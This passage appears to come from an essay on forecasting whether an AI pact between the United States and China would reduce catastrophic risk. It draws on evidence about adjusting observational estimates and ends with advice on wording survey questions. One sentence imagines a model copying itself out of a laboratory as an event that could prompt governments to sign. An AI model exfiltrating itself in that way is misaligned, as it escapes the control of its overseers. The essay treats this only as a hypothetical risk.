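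The adjusted estimates were still biased, typically by about $1,700 a year. But the trials were small, so their own estimates had a chance error of about $2,100, roughly the same as the total error after adjustment. On the same 37 trials, LaLonde's method had a bias of about $4,500, and Dehejia and Wahba's had a bias of about $4,000. Giving the older methods data on more people hardly helped. The improvement came from combining longer work histories with a model flexible enough to use them.

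Adjustment has done worse in other fields. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, studied 663 advertising experiments at Facebook with more than 5,000 facts about each user. In the median experiment, advertising raised the rate of outcomes such as purchases by 5%, while the better of two adjustment methods gave 24%. They attributed the error to incomplete data, because Facebook doesn't keep all the details of the auctions that decide who sees an advertisement. Bernard, Bryan and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?*, used 44 trials in developing countries to estimate the likely bias in studies without randomisation, and concluded that such studies would miss many important effects even with unlimited participants.

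Medicine falls in between. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 cases in which researchers had tried to reproduce a particular trial from patient records. The correlation between their results and the trials' results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 where the researchers had copied the trial's design closely. The review left out policy interventions as too complex and too dependent on context.

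An AI pact probably resembles the Facebook experiments more than job training. Past earnings, which the tax records contain, explain much of who enrols in a course and what they earn later. But governments may sign a pact because of intelligence that the forecaster never sees, just as Facebook's auctions use details that the researchers lacked.

Even the tax records didn't capture one kind of selection. Many adults enrol because they have just lost a job, which their past earnings don't predict, so the model overestimated what they would have earned that year if they hadn't enrolled. The error soon disappeared because most of them would have found work again anyway. A similar error in a forecast about an AI pact might last longer, because a sudden discovery that leads governments to sign one, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory, could indicate a danger that lasts for decades.

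Forecasters can borrow the placebo test. After adjusting for alarm, they can check whether worlds that adopt the pact still differ from those that don't in something the pact couldn't have changed, such as the number of serious AI incidents in the year before the signing. If they expect more incidents in alarmed worlds that sign than in alarmed worlds that don't, adjusting for alarm hasn't fully accounted for the danger.

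### Judgements in place of data

One objection is that the tests above used data on real earnings and real patients, while a forecaster adjusting for alarm has to guess all seven numbers. The formula can't correct a bad guess. It could even make a hunch look more reliable than it is, since anyone who wants the pact to look effective can raise the baseline risk until it does. A person with good instincts might do better by estimating the effect directly than by multiplying seven uncertain numbers.

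Statisticians rely on judgement too, though less. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) notes that data provide no evidence about an unmeasured confounder, and reports advice to use values that subject experts find plausible. But statisticians use judgement to supplement a great deal of evidence, whereas if governments never sign a pact, nothing will ever contradict a bad estimate of what the risk would have been with one.

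The best reply is that the procedure shows where people disagree. Suppose a second forecaster accepts six of the seven numbers but puts the risk in alarmed worlds without a pact at 12% instead of 20%, expecting alarmed governments to manage quite well alone. Both forecasters put the risk at 14.7% if governments sign. If governments don't sign, the first puts it at 36.3% and the second at 34.8%. These forecasts are nearly the same, even though the first forecaster believes the pact removes 9.1 points of risk in adopting worlds and the second believes it removes 2.6. A reader who saw only the forecasts would miss that disagreement.

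The two forecasters now have a specific question to argue about, and they could look for evidence in what alarmed governments have done about AI without a treaty, or in how well countries controlled other dangerous technologies before any agreement existed. They may still disagree, but their disagreement will be explicit rather than hidden in a single percentage.

The procedure also shows which disagreements matter. If the forecasters put the share of alarmed worlds at 20% or 40% instead of 30%, the average effect changes only from 6.5 points to 6 or 7. They would do better to spend their time on the risk without a pact.

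Some of the numbers can also be scored, because by the end of 2029 it will be clear whether the public was alarmed and whether governments signed. A forecaster who was badly wrong about both deserves less trust on the rest, although being right about both wouldn't show that the estimated effect was right.

### Wording the question

Suppose a survey organiser wants to know what an AI pact would do, and begins with "How likely is catastrophe if there is an AI pact?" Respondents need definitions first. "The pact" can be the agreement described at the start of the procedure, and "catastrophe" can mean that AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at some time before 2050. The organiser should then choose a wording for each purpose:

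| Poor wording | Problem | Improved wording |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is catastrophe if there is an AI pact? | Some people will consider why governments signed, and others won't | Suppose you learn that the United States and China have signed the pact by 31 December 2029. Allowing for whatever led them to sign, and for the chance that the pact later collapses, how likely is catastrophe? |
| How likely is catastrophe if there is no pact? | It describes governments that may never have wanted one | Suppose both governments are certain to sign the pact, but an accident unrelated to AI stops them and nobody revives it. They remain free to take other measures. How likely is catastrophe? |
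| How likely is catastrophe if the Senate rejects the pact? | People may imagine a crushing defeat, or a scandal that explains it | Suppose the Senate rejects the pact by one vote because a supporter changed sides over a road-building bill, and nobody revives it. How likely is catastrophe? How likely would it be if that senator had voted in favour? |
| How much would a successful pact reduce the risk? | A pact that ended in catastrophe wouldn't count as successful | Suppose AI is the leading issue for American voters in June 2029. How likely is catastrophe if the governments sign the pact that December, and how likely if an unrelated accident stops them for good? Now answer again, supposing that few voters care about AI. |

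The last wording supplies the risks needed for standardisation, but the organiser would also need to ask how likely each level of public concern is. An organiser with room for only two questions should use the improved versions of the first two. Both describe the same governments, with and without the pact, so subtracting one answer from the other gives the pact's effect in worlds where governments adopt it.
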